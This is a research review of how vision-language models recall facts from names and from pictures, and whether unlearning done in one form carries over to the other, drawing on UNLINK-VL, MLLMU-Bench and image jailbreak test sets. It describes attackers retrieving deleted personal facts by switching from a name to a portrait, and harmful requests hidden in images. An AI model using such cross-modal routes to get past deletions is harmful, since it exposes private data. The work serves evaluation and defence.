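Venhoff and colleagues compared how well 14 models answered factual questions about entities when given names and when given pictures. They drew images from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write a factual question about each. They discarded a question if the model misidentified the entity, and continued until each model had answered 1,000 valid questions. For models that combine a vision encoder with an existing language model, they took the score with names from the original language model, and for models trained on images from the start, they took it from the model itself.

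The table below shows eight of the 14. The last two columns give the scores when the model was prompted to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 36% | 31% | 42% | 40% |
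| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

Without reasoning, 11 of the 14 models did worse with pictures. The two Gemma-3 models showed no loss, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did slightly better with pictures. Some of the 11 losses are too small to mean much individually. For example, with 1,000 questions, the two-point gap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is about one standard error if the two scores are independent.

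Forgetting during training may also contribute to the large gaps for the LLaVA models. Training on images changes the weights of the original language model, so LLaVA may have lost some facts rather than failing to retrieve them from a picture. But forgetting can't fully explain the gaps, because Cohen and colleagues still found a gap of 18 percentage points when they compared names and pictures within the same LLaVA model.

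Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found an even larger gap in seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families. They kept a question only if the model could identify the picture, could answer when given both the picture and the name, and could not guess the answer from a meaningless image. The models then answered 84.7% correctly from the name alone and 42.1% from the picture alone. This screening favours names, because it required a correct answer with the name present but not with the picture alone. Still, the result suggests that an attacker who has only a photograph would miss about half the facts that a name could retrieve.

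Newer models have narrowed the gap between names and pictures for entities they know well. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 88.0% with names and 85.9% with pictures on entities that Liu, Chen and colleagues selected because their models could identify them both ways. Without that selection, scores also reflect failures to recognise the entity. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 32.4% of encyclopedic questions when given the entity's name, 34.5% when given the name and a picture, and 23.9% when only the picture identified the entity.

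Often the model lacks the fact. On one of two sets of picture questions in *GraphSeer* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B could name the entity in 47% of cases but gave the right fact in 11%. Putting the name in the question raised the share of right facts to only 14%.

Models sometimes recall facts better from a picture than from a name. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, taught LLaVA-1.5-7B the profiles of invented people. In one test before any deletion, the model answered correctly about the people whose profiles were to be kept 69% of the time from a photograph and 36% from a name. Facts that a model learns together with a face may be easier to retrieve from the face, which matters for the many deletion studies that use invented people.

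### Tracing the two routes

Venhoff and colleagues next looked for the components responsible. They chose three LLaVA models with large losses, together with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had little or none. Causal tracing needs a separate run for every component it tests, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of all the components at once. They took 100 correctly answered questions per model and added random noise to the name's tokens, or to the image tokens. They then scored each feed-forward or attention output at each token as

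$$a = \Big|\sum_d G_d\,\big(H_d^{\text{clean}} - H_d^{\text{corrupted}}\big)\Big|.$$

$H_d$ is the $d$-th number in the component's output, so the bracket is how much the noise changed it. $G_d$ is the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that number affects the gap between the clean and corrupted predictions. A high score means restoring the component would probably bring back the model's original prediction.

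All the text models depended on the early layers at the name's tokens and the middle-to-late layers at the last position. With pictures, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also used both, with image tokens in place of the name's tokens, while the LLaVA models used only the middle-to-late layers at the last position.

The researchers then tested at which layers each model represents what a picture shows. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal vectors. The probes used the vectors at the question's tokens to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture contained. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well at every layer. However, a probe can show only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Recognising a kind of object is also easier than recognising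 a particular person.

In a third experiment, Venhoff and colleagues collected 100 questions per LLaVA model that the model got wrong from the picture but its original language model got right from the name. They copied the language model's early feed-forward outputs for the name's tokens into the LLaVA model while it processed the picture. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the same outputs to a random position.

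The experiment shows that the missing early step matters, because the rest of the LLaVA model can often answer correctly once it has that step's outputs. But nearly two thirds of the errors remained, and putting the outputs in a random place produced almost half as much improvement.

### Is late recognition the whole explanation?

If models do worse with pictures because they recognise the entity too late, the gap should be smaller for entities they recognise early. Cohen and colleagues tested this in two versions of LLaVA-MORE-8B. They froze the image tokens at an early layer, so that the language model could not process them until layer 20, and checked whether it could still name the entity. With one vision encoder, it named almost half the entities even when they froze the tokens before the first layer.

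The loss was no smaller for these early-recognised entities. In one version, accuracy was 18.2 percentage points lower with a picture than with a name for entities recognised early, and 15.4 points lower for those recognised late. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity was available in the image tokens but did not reach the question's tokens in time. If so, late recognition would be partly due to slow transfer within the model.

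Nikankin and colleagues copied image representations from later layers back into earlier ones, so that the early layers could process an image in a form closer to text. Across five tasks, this closed about a third of the gap between image and text accuracy. On factual recall, however, it raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points for Qwen2-VL-7B, 2.4 for Pixtral-12B and 1.8 for Gemma-3-12B. In the LLaVA models that Venhoff and colleagues studied, the same technique corrected 13% of the errors, fewer than copying to a random position did.

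Studies also disagree about where LLaVA looks up facts from a picture. Venhoff and colleagues found no important early site at the image tokens. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) found that the feed-forward networks in the first four layers were causally important for visual questions. Ko and colleagues located the lookup in layers 7 to 12 for faces and layers 0 to 5 for names.

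Different methods may explain some of this. Venhoff and colleagues added noise to pictures of well-known subjects, while Ko and colleagues swapped the portraits of invented people whose profiles they had just taught to the model. Recent training with portraits could create a direct link from face to fact that the original training did not produce. Exact layer numbers from one study therefore don't apply to another, but Ko and colleagues also found separate depths for names and faces in two Qwen models.

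### What changes when the model writes the name first

A model that reasons in text can partly avoid the problem. Given the portrait, it generates "This is Mara Ellingsen", and those words become input for the rest of the answer. The name's tokens then pass through the early layers, so the model can recall facts as it ordinarily does from a name.

The scores with reasoning fit this explanation. In tests by Venhoff and colleagues, reasoning raised most models' scores more when they were given pictures than when they were given names. Pixtral-12B rose from 36% to 48% with pictures and from 41% to 45% with names, so its picture score no longer trailed its name score. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point, and the researchers note that reasoning often made its responses less structured.

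In models that reason routinely, the first step, recognizing the pictured entity, has become the main obstacle. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four such models, including Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3.8-27B, on questions about pictured entities. Misrecognition accounted for 76.3% of the errors, and 84.9% of those errors disappeared when the question included the entity's name. Venhoff and colleagues had excluded misidentified entities, so these figures complement theirs.

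Min and colleagues also studied questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time. Inserting a distinctive visual detail into its reasoning, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter, raised recognition by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for a general description of the picture. A photograph that shows such a detail might therefore help a model recall a fact that it wouldn't recall from another photograph of the same subject.

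A model that has unlearned Mara Ellingsen's address by name might also withhold it when asked about her portrait if its reasoning includes writing her name before it answers. This is a conjecture, and a related experiment by Paraselli and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. They found that step-by-step reasoning did little to make models treat pictured and named entities alike when a text contradicted what the models had learned about those entities.

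### When can the worse key become the better one?

Let $a_N$ and $a_P$ be the shares of facts that a model gives from a name and from a picture before deletion. Let $s_N$ and $s_P$ be the shares of those facts that remain obtainable in the same way afterwards. The picture is then the better key if

$$a_P\,s_P > a_N\,s_N, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \frac{s_P}{s_N} > \frac{a_N}{a_P}.$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures of Venhoff and colleagues give a threshold of $30/19 \approx 1.6$. After a deletion, pictures extract more facts than names only if the share of facts that survives for pictures is more than 1.6 times the share that survives for names. For GPT-4o the threshold is $77/73 \approx 1.05$, so a small imbalance would be enough. As models get better at recalling facts from images, a less uneven deletion is enough to make pictures more useful than names to an attacker.

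An attacker can try both the name and the picture. Even if the picture remains less effective overall, it adds to the risk whenever it retrieves a fact that the name no longer does.

### From a different route to a missed edit

In the lookup formula, deletion training on typed questions changes the neurons that respond to Mara Ellingsen's name. If her portrait eventually activates the same neurons, the change affects both inputs. If it activates other neurons that also lead to "Tromsø", those may stay as they were, leaving the fact retrievable from the picture. The experiments described so far do not establish that this happens.

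Nikankin and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how much the components used for text and images differ. In three models, they found the circuit for each task, meaning the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that reproduces more than 80% of the model's performance. The text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components on average. The overlap was almost zero in the parts that process the name or the image, 12% in the parts that process the question, and 38% in the parts that produce the answer.

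The researchers then swapped parts between the circuits. Swapping the parts for the question or the answer barely changed performance, although these parts consisted mostly of different components. Swapping the parts that process the name and the image reduced performance to that of randomly chosen components. The model thus has more than one set of components that can do the later steps, and disabling one set does not necessarily disable the other. However, a deletion that suppresses the answer at the last position could affect responses to both inputs, because the circuits overlap most there.

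Typed text does not pass through the projector, so editing the projector cannot remove facts the model recalls from a typed name. As expected, *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* found that projector edits left answers to text-only questions intact. Edits to the language model's layers, however, can affect image inputs as well as text, because image tokens pass through every one of those layers in models of this design.

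Ko and colleagues came close to a direct test. They deleted people from LLaVA-1.5 first by name and then by photograph, changing only the feed-forward layers that tracing had identified for each input. The model's accuracy on photographs of the deleted people fell from 72% to 38%, while its accuracy on the names of people to be retained fell only from 36% to 34%. When they changed all the layers instead, accuracy on the photographs fell only to 64%, and accuracy on the names fell to 18%.

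Editing the layers that handle faces can therefore leave the model able to recall facts from names. But the name results cover the people the model was supposed to remember, and a well-targeted deletion should leave facts about them intact anyway. The results don't show how often the model still gave facts about the deleted people when prompted with their names, after a deletion that used only photographs.

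*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against a neat division of the model into a language side and a vision side. The researchers taught Qwen3-VL models facts about 60 invented people, then deleted five of those people by changing only the language side, only the vision side, or both. In the 8-billion-parameter model, recall of facts about the deleted people fell from 98.6% to 14.3% when the language side was changed, 19.5% when the vision side was changed, and 21.0% when both were. In the 2-billion-parameter model, changing the vision side alone worked best. If each side held its own copy of the facts, changing both should have worked best in both models. However, the scores combine questions that use names with questions that use images, so they do not show which kind of question could still retrieve the facts.

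*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) more directly links internal components to whether deletion transfers between text and images. In models that closely combine the two, targeting the layers that most influence transfer more than halved the difference in how well deletion worked for each. The choice of layers can therefore affect how far a deletion transfers, but this doesn't show that separate routes cause every failure.

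Gu and colleagues' deletion method selects the strongest feed-forward activations at the name's tokens for typed questions and at the image tokens for questions with pictures. It then disturbs those activations in a frozen copy of the model and trains the original model to imitate the disturbed copy.

### Models that use the same layers for both

Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognise what a picture shows early enough to recall facts about it using the same layers they use for names. Deleting a fact by name might therefore carry over to pictures better in these models than in LLaVA. An attacker would gain little from using a portrait if it activated the same altered neurons.

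A model can use the same layers for text and images but different neurons within them, since each layer contains thousands. Gemma-3-12B was one of the three models in which Nikankin and colleagues found little overlap between the circuits for text and images. Venhoff and colleagues compared whole feed-forward and attention blocks, which is too coarse to show whether the neurons differ.

Paraselli and colleagues also gave models a text that contradicted a fact the models had learned, then asked about the entity by name or by picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B kept to the learned answer in 2.2% of cases when given the building's name and 83.0% when given a picture. Gemma-3-27B showed hardly any difference between the two.

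Their explanation is again timing. When the input names the entity, early attention to the contradicting text suppresses the feed-forward networks that would recall the learned fact. With a picture, the model recognises the entity too late for this to happen. The experiment changed the input text, not the weights, so it is only a parallel to deletion. But it shows that an intervention can work for names and fail for pictures even when the model recalls facts equally well from both. If deletion by name failed in the same way, the leak could be large, because pictures originally gave access to as many facts as names did.

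## Does a fact deleted by name stay deleted when the model is shown a picture?

Facts deleted by name can usually still be retrieved with a picture. Liu, Chen and colleagues used text passages to make Qwen3-VL-8B forget facts about well-known people, places and works. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 49.8% on questions that named these entities, but only from 82.6% to 71.0% when a picture replaced the name. Pictures went from slightly worse than names at retrieving the facts to much better.

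Studies have found different results for the reverse case, in which researchers delete a fact using pictures and the user types a name. In some experiments the model also became worse at recalling the fact from the name, and in others this recall did not change. The results differ partly because of what the model had to forget and how well it had learned it.

### How UNLINK-VL tests names against pictures

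Liu, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark for this comparison, UNLINK-VL. Each question has two versions, one that names the subject and one that shows a picture of it. The facts cover 250 entities and come from Wikidata, a public database.

The researchers did not have the models' original training data, so they used one model from each family to write 13,173 short passages per family from the Wikidata facts. Each passage has a text version, which names the entity, and a picture version, which adds an image and replaces the name with a phrase such as "the person in the picture". They ran gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and refusal training separately on each version, so the kind of input varied while the facts stayed the same.

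They then tested each model with both kinds of question. The forget set has 11,906 direct questions about the 250 targets, plus a reworded version of each. Another 3,398 questions require two linked facts. The retain set has 20,351 questions about 500 related entities that the model should still know. Each target has two pictures, one for training and one for testing, so a deletion that affected only one picture would not score well.

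The tests covered Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, and the main results are for the two Qwen models.

### One deletion in numbers

Accuracy before the deletion was a little higher for names than for pictures, so Liu, Chen and colleagues compare the share of it that each deletion removes. Let $T$ stand for text that names the entity and $M$ for text with a picture. If $A_b$ is the accuracy on questions of kind $b$ before deletion, and $A_{a\to b}$ is the accuracy on them after a deletion trained on kind $a$, the share lost is

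$$F_{a\to b} = \frac{A_b - A_{a\to b}}{A_b}.$$

For NPO trained on names, with all the model's weights free to change, this gives

$$F_{T\to T} = \frac{85.1-49.8}{85.1} \approx 41\%, \qquad F_{T\to M} = \frac{82.6-71.0}{82.6} \approx 14\%.$$

The difference between the two, 27.4 percentage points before rounding, is the transfer penalty. It measures how much less effective a deletion is on the kind of question not used in training. When the same method was trained on pictures, the shares were 45% for pictures and 26% for names, a penalty of 19.2 points.

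| Deletion trained on | Questions use | Before | After | Share lost | Share lost on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Names | 85.1% | 49.8% | 41% | 18% |
| Names | Pictures | 82.6% | 71.0% | 14% | 15% |
| Pictures | Pictures | 82.6% | 45.2% | 45% | 18% |
| Pictures | Names | 85.1% | 62.9% | 26% | 15% |

In one example from Liu, Chen and colleagues, the model had unlearned Taylor Swift's birthplace by name. It replied that it did not know the exact location when the question named her, but correctly answered West Reading when the question showed her picture.

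After either deletion, questions that use the kind of input left out of the training recover more facts. Asking with a picture recovers 71.0% of the answers after deletion by name, and asking by name recovers 62.9% after deletion by picture. Someone who tries both would probably get more. UNLINK-VL has no score for this, but *CAUSE* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports one for its own deletion method, which trains on both kinds of input. Of 149 deleted facts about invented people, 20.1% were recoverable with a name or a picture, including 6.0% for which either one worked. The other leaks, about 70% of the total, appeared with only one kind of question, so a tester who used the other kind would miss them.

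The results for related entities make it doubtful that deletion by name reached pictured targets at all. Pictured questions about the targets lost 14% of their accuracy, while those about related entities, which the model should have kept answering, lost 15%. The deletion seems to have made the model somewhat worse at recalling facts about this kind of entity from a picture, whether or not the entity was a target. Deletion by picture was more selective when the test used names, with a loss of 26% for the targets and 15% for related entities.

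### Other deletion methods and a larger model

NPO with full fine-tuning removed the most knowledge and also had the largest penalties. Across all four methods, each run with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, the penalty averaged 21.2 points for deletion by name (range 15.9 to 27.4) and 12.2 points for deletion by picture (range 6.4 to 19.2). Deletion by picture had the smaller penalty in all eight comparisons.

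A penalty measured in percentage points tends to be larger when a deletion removes more. Dividing one share by the other avoids this, and the asymmetry then looks even steadier. Deletion by name was 19% to 34% as effective on pictures as on names, while deletion by picture was 58% to 66% as effective on names as on pictures.

The other methods raise the same doubt about selectivity. After deletion by name, accuracy fell by an average of 8.5% on pictured targets and 10.0% on pictured neighbours. After deletion by picture, it fell by an average of 19.1% on named targets and 10.6% on named neighbours. So deletion by picture carried over to names to some extent, but the averages show no sign that deletion by name had a targeted effect on pictures.

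Qwen3-VL-8B kept most of its other abilities after deletion with LoRA, scoring close to its original level on most of the ten general benchmarks. The clearest loss was on ScienceQA, a benchmark of science questions, where gradient ascent lowered the score from 74.3 to about 68.5.

Gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. The forget set has about 48 questions for each entity. Even if the model got either all or none of each entity's questions right, leaving only 250 independent observations, the standard error of an accuracy figure would be about 3 points.

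Liu, Chen and colleagues did not look inside the models to explain the asymmetry, but it would be consistent with models using partly different components to retrieve a fact from a name and from a picture. The asymmetry does not hold for everything a developer might delete. Research on harmful requests has found that deletion in text carries over well to images.

Qwen3-VL-32B, which has four times as many weights, behaved almost the same. With LoRA, its penalties were 14.0 to 16.2 points for deletion by name and 6.3 to 10.3 for deletion by picture, compared with 15.9 to 18.4 and 6.4 to 10.6 for the smaller model. The larger model also forgot slightly less, by up to 2.8 points. Both models used rank-32 LoRA, which is a smaller fraction of the larger model, so the difference in forgetting may reflect the size of the edit rather than greater resistance to forgetting.

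Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, found a bigger effect of model size with invented people. When the question supplied both the name and a portrait, LLaVA-1.5-7B still gave 21.8% of the deleted details after NPO, and LLaVA-1.5-13B gave 36.1%. Patil and colleagues had found the opposite for the same two models, but they continued each deletion until the answer's probability had fallen by a set amount, while Kwon and colleagues trained both models for the same number of rounds. A larger model may need more training to forget as much.

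### Reworded questions and questions in two steps

UNLINK-VL also tests changing the wording and the kind of input together. After the NPO deletion by name, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 49.8% of the original named questions correctly. Rewording the questions raised accuracy to 55.6%, while replacing the name with a picture raised it to 71.0%. Doing both gave 69.4%, slightly less than the picture alone.

With every method, rewording the questions after deletion by name raised accuracy on named questions, by 0.7 to 5.8 points, but never on pictured ones. Even before the deletion, rewording made pictured questions slightly harder, lowering accuracy from 82.6% to 79.4%. In these tests, the extra leakage came from switching to a kind of input that the deletion had not covered, and combining that switch with rewording added no more. However, the rewordings were harmless paraphrases, and a jailbreak might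 add more.

The two-step questions have answers that follow from a deleted fact. If a model has unlearned that Mara Ellingsen lives in Tromsø, one such question might be "Which country is her home town in?" The model has to recall the town internally or find the answer another way.

Using NPO to delete facts by name lowered accuracy on these two-step questions from 69.7% to 53.1% when the question named the entity, and from 66.9% to 61.8% when it included a picture of the entity instead. Before the deletion, accuracy on named two-step questions was about 15 points lower than on direct ones, but afterward it was slightly higher. Across all methods and both kinds of input, the models still answered between 50.7% and 65.2% of the two-step questions correctly.

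Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can recover deleted knowledge through related facts. But a correct answer to a two-step question reveals less than the deleted fact. The answer "Norway" does not reveal "Tromsø", and a model might guess the country from a Scandinavian name. The two-step results suggest that some of the deleted knowledge still influences the model's answers, but they do not show how much of it an attacker could extract.

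### Did the model know the fact in the first place?

A fact that a model never learned will look as if it has been deleted. This matters most when a model retrieves facts better from names than from pictures. Suppose a model gives the correct address for 80% of people when shown their names and 15% when shown their portraits, and a deletion by name lowers these figures to 20% and 12%. The deletion removed three quarters of the addresses that names could retrieve but only a fifth of those that portraits could, even though the final scores alone make portraits seem the safer input.

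Kwon and colleagues found that this problem affects widely used benchmarks. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the invented people in MLLMU-Bench and in FIUBench, another collection of fictitious faces and profiles, and tested what it had learned before they deleted anything. When the model had to name the person in a portrait, it typically gave each token of the right name a probability of about 4% for FIUBench and 10% for MLLMU-Bench. Causal tracing showed clear sites of recall for real public figures, but only weak and scattered effects for the people in FIUBench.

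They identified two causes. The benchmarks contain few examples of each person, and most of their questions require the model to both recognise a face and recall a fact, with no easier questions that link the name to the fact. In a small experiment with one invented person, learning improved as the number of questions rose from 20 to 160, and was best when 70% of the questions supplied the name along with the picture.

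Kwon and colleagues used these results to build a new benchmark, ReMem, which covers 20 people, with 100 images and 100 questions for each. After training on it, LLaVA-1.5-7B reproduced 91.5% of the personal details exactly, and 81.3% when the pictures and wording were new. For the people to be forgotten, NPO then lowered the figure to 21.8% when questions gave the name with a portrait, and to 20.8% with only the portrait. The deletion training included both kinds of question, and both came with a picture, so the similar results do not show that deletion transfers from one kind of input to the other.

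UNLINK-VL largely avoids the problem because Liu, Chen and colleagues kept only entities that both model families recognised by name and by picture. Each target's two pictures had to pass separately, and the related entities in the retain set were screened the same way. The screening checks whole entities, not individual facts, so some unknown facts remain, but comparing the shares lost adjusts for them.

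The screening also limits what we can learn about privacy from the benchmark. It selects entities that two model families have learned well, such as celebrities and famous landmarks, which probably appeared in the training data thousands of times. A private person's address might appear only once or twice, so a model would probably memorize it less strongly, and deleting it might then affect names and pictures differently.

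### What benchmarks with invented people found

Liu, Dou and colleagues tested in MLLMU-Bench whether text-only deletion is enough. They applied gradient ascent to LLaVA-1.5-7B with 5% of the invented people as the forget set, once with only the written profiles and once with the portraits included. On multiple-choice questions, each version worked better on the kind of input it had used, as in UNLINK-VL. On open-ended and fill-in-the-blank questions, text-only deletion worked better whether or not the question included a portrait.

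That second result contradicts UNLINK-VL, but it may have little to do with forgetting. On open-ended questions, the text deletion also did more harm to answers about the people to be retained and about real celebrities, so it may have damaged the model's general ability to write answers. The model also knew little before the deletion, when it filled in 25.8% of the blanks about the people to be forgotten. According to Liu, Dou and colleagues, the fill-in-the-blank questions include the person's name. If the version with a portrait does too, a model could answer it without recognising the face.

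CLEAR, another benchmark of this kind, adds portraits to TOFU's 200 fictitious authors. Its developers compared 11 methods and found that deletion worked better with both kinds of input than with either one alone, which fits the general pattern. However, *MMUnlearner* (2025) and *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which each propose a deletion method, both found results less stable on CLEAR than on MLLMU-Bench. *MMUnlearner* attributes this to unstable visual features that models learn from CLEAR's portraits, which make the outcome of a deletion hard to predict.

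*UMU-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) was the first of these papers to focus on the mismatch between inputs. It includes both a text question and a question with an image for every fact about 500 invented and 153 real people. Deletion using only text or only images worked best on questions of the same type, and training on a mixture improved deletion on both types.

Li, Tan and colleagues later ran several methods on this benchmark with LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used gradient difference, trained on pictures, to make the model forget 5% of the people. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions then fell from 88% to 36% when the question showed the person's picture, but only from 74% to 70% when it gave the name. These scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests a test of 50 questions, so the drop for names may be only two answers. With 15% of the people to forget, accuracy fell from 89.3% to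 40.0% for pictures and from 70.7% to 56.7% for names.

Deletion by picture therefore carried over to names less well than in UNLINK-VL. The model also lost much of its ability to fill in blanks about anyone from a portrait. In the run with 5% to forget, its accuracy on blanks paired with portraits of the people to be retained fell from 89.6% to 46.3%. Training on both kinds of input reduced the targets' scores to 32% for pictures and 28% for names, but the retained people's scores also dropped, to 40% and 33%.

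### Forgetting a person or forgetting some facts about them

Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built *PPU-Bench* from facts about 500 real public figures rather than invented profiles. They removed questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered poorly, which left 12,167 questions with a picture and the same number without. They define the forget set as images with questions and answers.

In one experiment, the model had to forget everything about 30% of the people. Gradient difference lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions that showed these people in pictures from 60.4% to 14.0%, but its accuracy on questions that named them rose slightly, from 60.0% to 62.3%. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy similarly fell from 62.7% to 10.7% with pictures and did not fall with names. A developer who tested only with pictures would think the deletion had worked, even though anyone could still get the facts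 by typing a name.

Guang and colleagues explain this as a loss of recognition. If training penalises every fact that a person's picture brings out, the model can reduce the penalty by no longer recognising the face. The facts remain in the model, and the person's name still retrieves them. Tests with new photographs of the same people support this explanation. After this type of deletion, the new photographs recovered more facts than any of the other three kinds of attack tried, as one would expect if the model had mainly stopped recognising the particular pictures in the training data.

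In another experiment, the model had to forget only the sensitive facts about each person and keep the rest. It could not do this by failing to recognise the face, because it still had to recall harmless facts from the same portrait. This time the deletion carried over. Gradient difference lowered accuracy on the sensitive facts from 65.3% to 34.8% for pictures and from 60.2% to 31.2% for names, while accuracy on the other facts rose slightly.

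The model may have succeeded only by learning to avoid one type of question, whoever it concerned, because the sensitive facts belonged to the same category for everyone. Such a rule would apply equally to names and pictures. A further experiment fits this explanation. Guang and colleagues had language models choose which facts each person would want removed, so no single rule covered everyone. Gradient difference then lowered accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 58.9% for pictures and from 57.5% to 52.7% for names.

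### How much does design explain?

Expressing all these results as a share of the accuracy before deletion makes them easier to compare.

| Deletion | Trained on | Share lost, pictured questions | Share lost, named questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNLINK-VL, NPO | Names | 14% | 41% |
| UNLINK-VL, NPO | Pictures | 45% | 26% |
| UMU-Bench, gradient difference, 5% of people | Pictures | 59% | 5% |
| PPU-Bench, gradient difference, all facts about a person | Pictures | 77% | None |
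| PPU-Bench, gradient difference, sensitive facts only | Pictures | 47% | 48% |

The loss of recognition that Guang and colleagues describe cannot explain all the results in the table. In UNLINK-VL, deletion by picture also targeted everything about an entity, yet scores on questions that named the entity fell by 26%.

Retain sets, the examples a model should keep, may explain some of the difference. Gradient difference trains on them too, which discourages changes to anything except the pictured targets. Liu, Chen and colleagues list training data only for the entities to be forgotten, so nothing limits the spread of the damage. When Guang and colleagues used NPO to remove all facts about a person from Qwen3-VL-8B, performance fell by 10% on questions naming that person, but it also fell by 10% on questions naming the people to be retained. In UNLINK-VL, the named targets lost clearly more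 than their neighbours, so general damage explains only part of the loss there.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, point out that UMU-Bench and CLEAR test a deletion on the same examples used to train it. They trained on five pictures of each subject, tested on ten others, and found that deletion often worked less well on the new pictures. The 59% loss for pictured questions in UMU-Bench therefore probably overstates how much the model forgot the person and exaggerates the contrast with names. UNLINK-VL avoids this problem by reserving one picture of each target for testing.

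Chew and colleagues also found large differences between methods on the same facts. Their data cover real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, with some questions naming the subject and others showing a picture of it. On Qwen3-VL-8B, gradient difference cut the score by 93% for pictured questions and 86% for named ones. Representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes the model's internal vectors for the targets towards a random direction, cut the score by 96% for pictured questions but only 2% for named ones, even though the forget set included named questions.

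Comparisons between methods depend on the settings, however. In tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU clearly beat another method at one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and clearly lost to it at a rate five times higher. Most of the earlier benchmarks used a single configuration for every method.

A drop in accuracy can also overstate how much a model has forgotten. After RMU, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 2.5% of the four-option multiple-choice questions that included a picture, while random guessing would get about 25% right. A score so far below chance means that the model either fails to give a valid answer or avoids the right one, and it can only avoid the right answer if it retains some information about it.

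Invented facts are probably easier to delete than real ones. When Chew and colleagues deleted both kinds with the same settings, knowledge from a recent round of training collapsed in the first pass through the data, while knowledge from the original training faded much more slowly. A developer could also remove recently taught facts simply by restoring the earlier weights, which is impossible for facts from the original training. Strong results on MLLMU-Bench, CLEAR or UMU-Bench may therefore not carry over to a real person's data, even when the deletion covers both names and pictures.

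## Does the removal of harmful knowledge carry over between text and images?

Deletion trained only on text usually also stops a model from answering harmful requests made through images. However, the model can still give unsafe answers when written requests are shown in a wider variety of images. Deletion trained on images carries over less fully to typed harmful requests. For personal facts, in UNLINK-VL, a picture could still retrieve most of what the researchers had deleted by name.

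Most of these studies measure behaviour, not knowledge. A model can pass their tests by refusing while the knowledge stays in its weights.

### Training on text alone

An early test came from Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, a preprint that they later published as *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on typed harmful requests, using a loss with three parts:

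$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{no}} \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a harmful answer and $y_{\text{no}}$ a refusal. The first part is gradient ascent and the second is refusal training. The third penalises any difference between the model's predictions on harmless questions and those of the original model. The researchers applied LoRA to the language model and left the vision encoder and projector unchanged.

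They then attacked the models with images. One test set, Jailbreak in Pieces, combines a harmless-looking typed request with an image that supplies the harmful part. Another, JailBreakV, draws on eight sources of attacks. LlamaGuard, a language model that labels answers as safe or unsafe, judged the results:

| Model | Attack | Unsafe before | Unsafe after text-only deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Jailbreak in Pieces | 75.7% | 7.5% |
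| LLaVA-1.5-7B | JailBreakV | 37.5% | 1.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Jailbreak in Pieces | 54.9% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | JailBreakV | 40.7% | 1.6% |

When the typed part of a request already states the harm, a model can refuse without using the image. The fall on Jailbreak in Pieces is therefore the stronger evidence, because its typed text reveals little about the harm. The deletion also did not work by making the models unable to use images, since LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 68.2% of ordinary questions about images correctly before the deletion and 68.5% after.

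Training on images worked less well than training on text, and it took more than six times as long. Chakraborty and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to unlearn harmful content using FigStep, a small set of pictures that each contain a harmful request as written text. The model's unsafe answers fell from 37.5% to 21.0% on JailBreakV and from 16.2% to 11.1% on typed requests.

The researchers conclude that the range of harms in the training data matters more than whether the data include images. FigStep's pictures are few and look alike, while the typed requests covered many kinds of harm, so comparing the two doesn't show that images are a poor way to train a model to unlearn. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model to refuse a varied collection of image attacks, only 6.8% of its answers on JailBreakV were unsafe.

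### Both directions in three models

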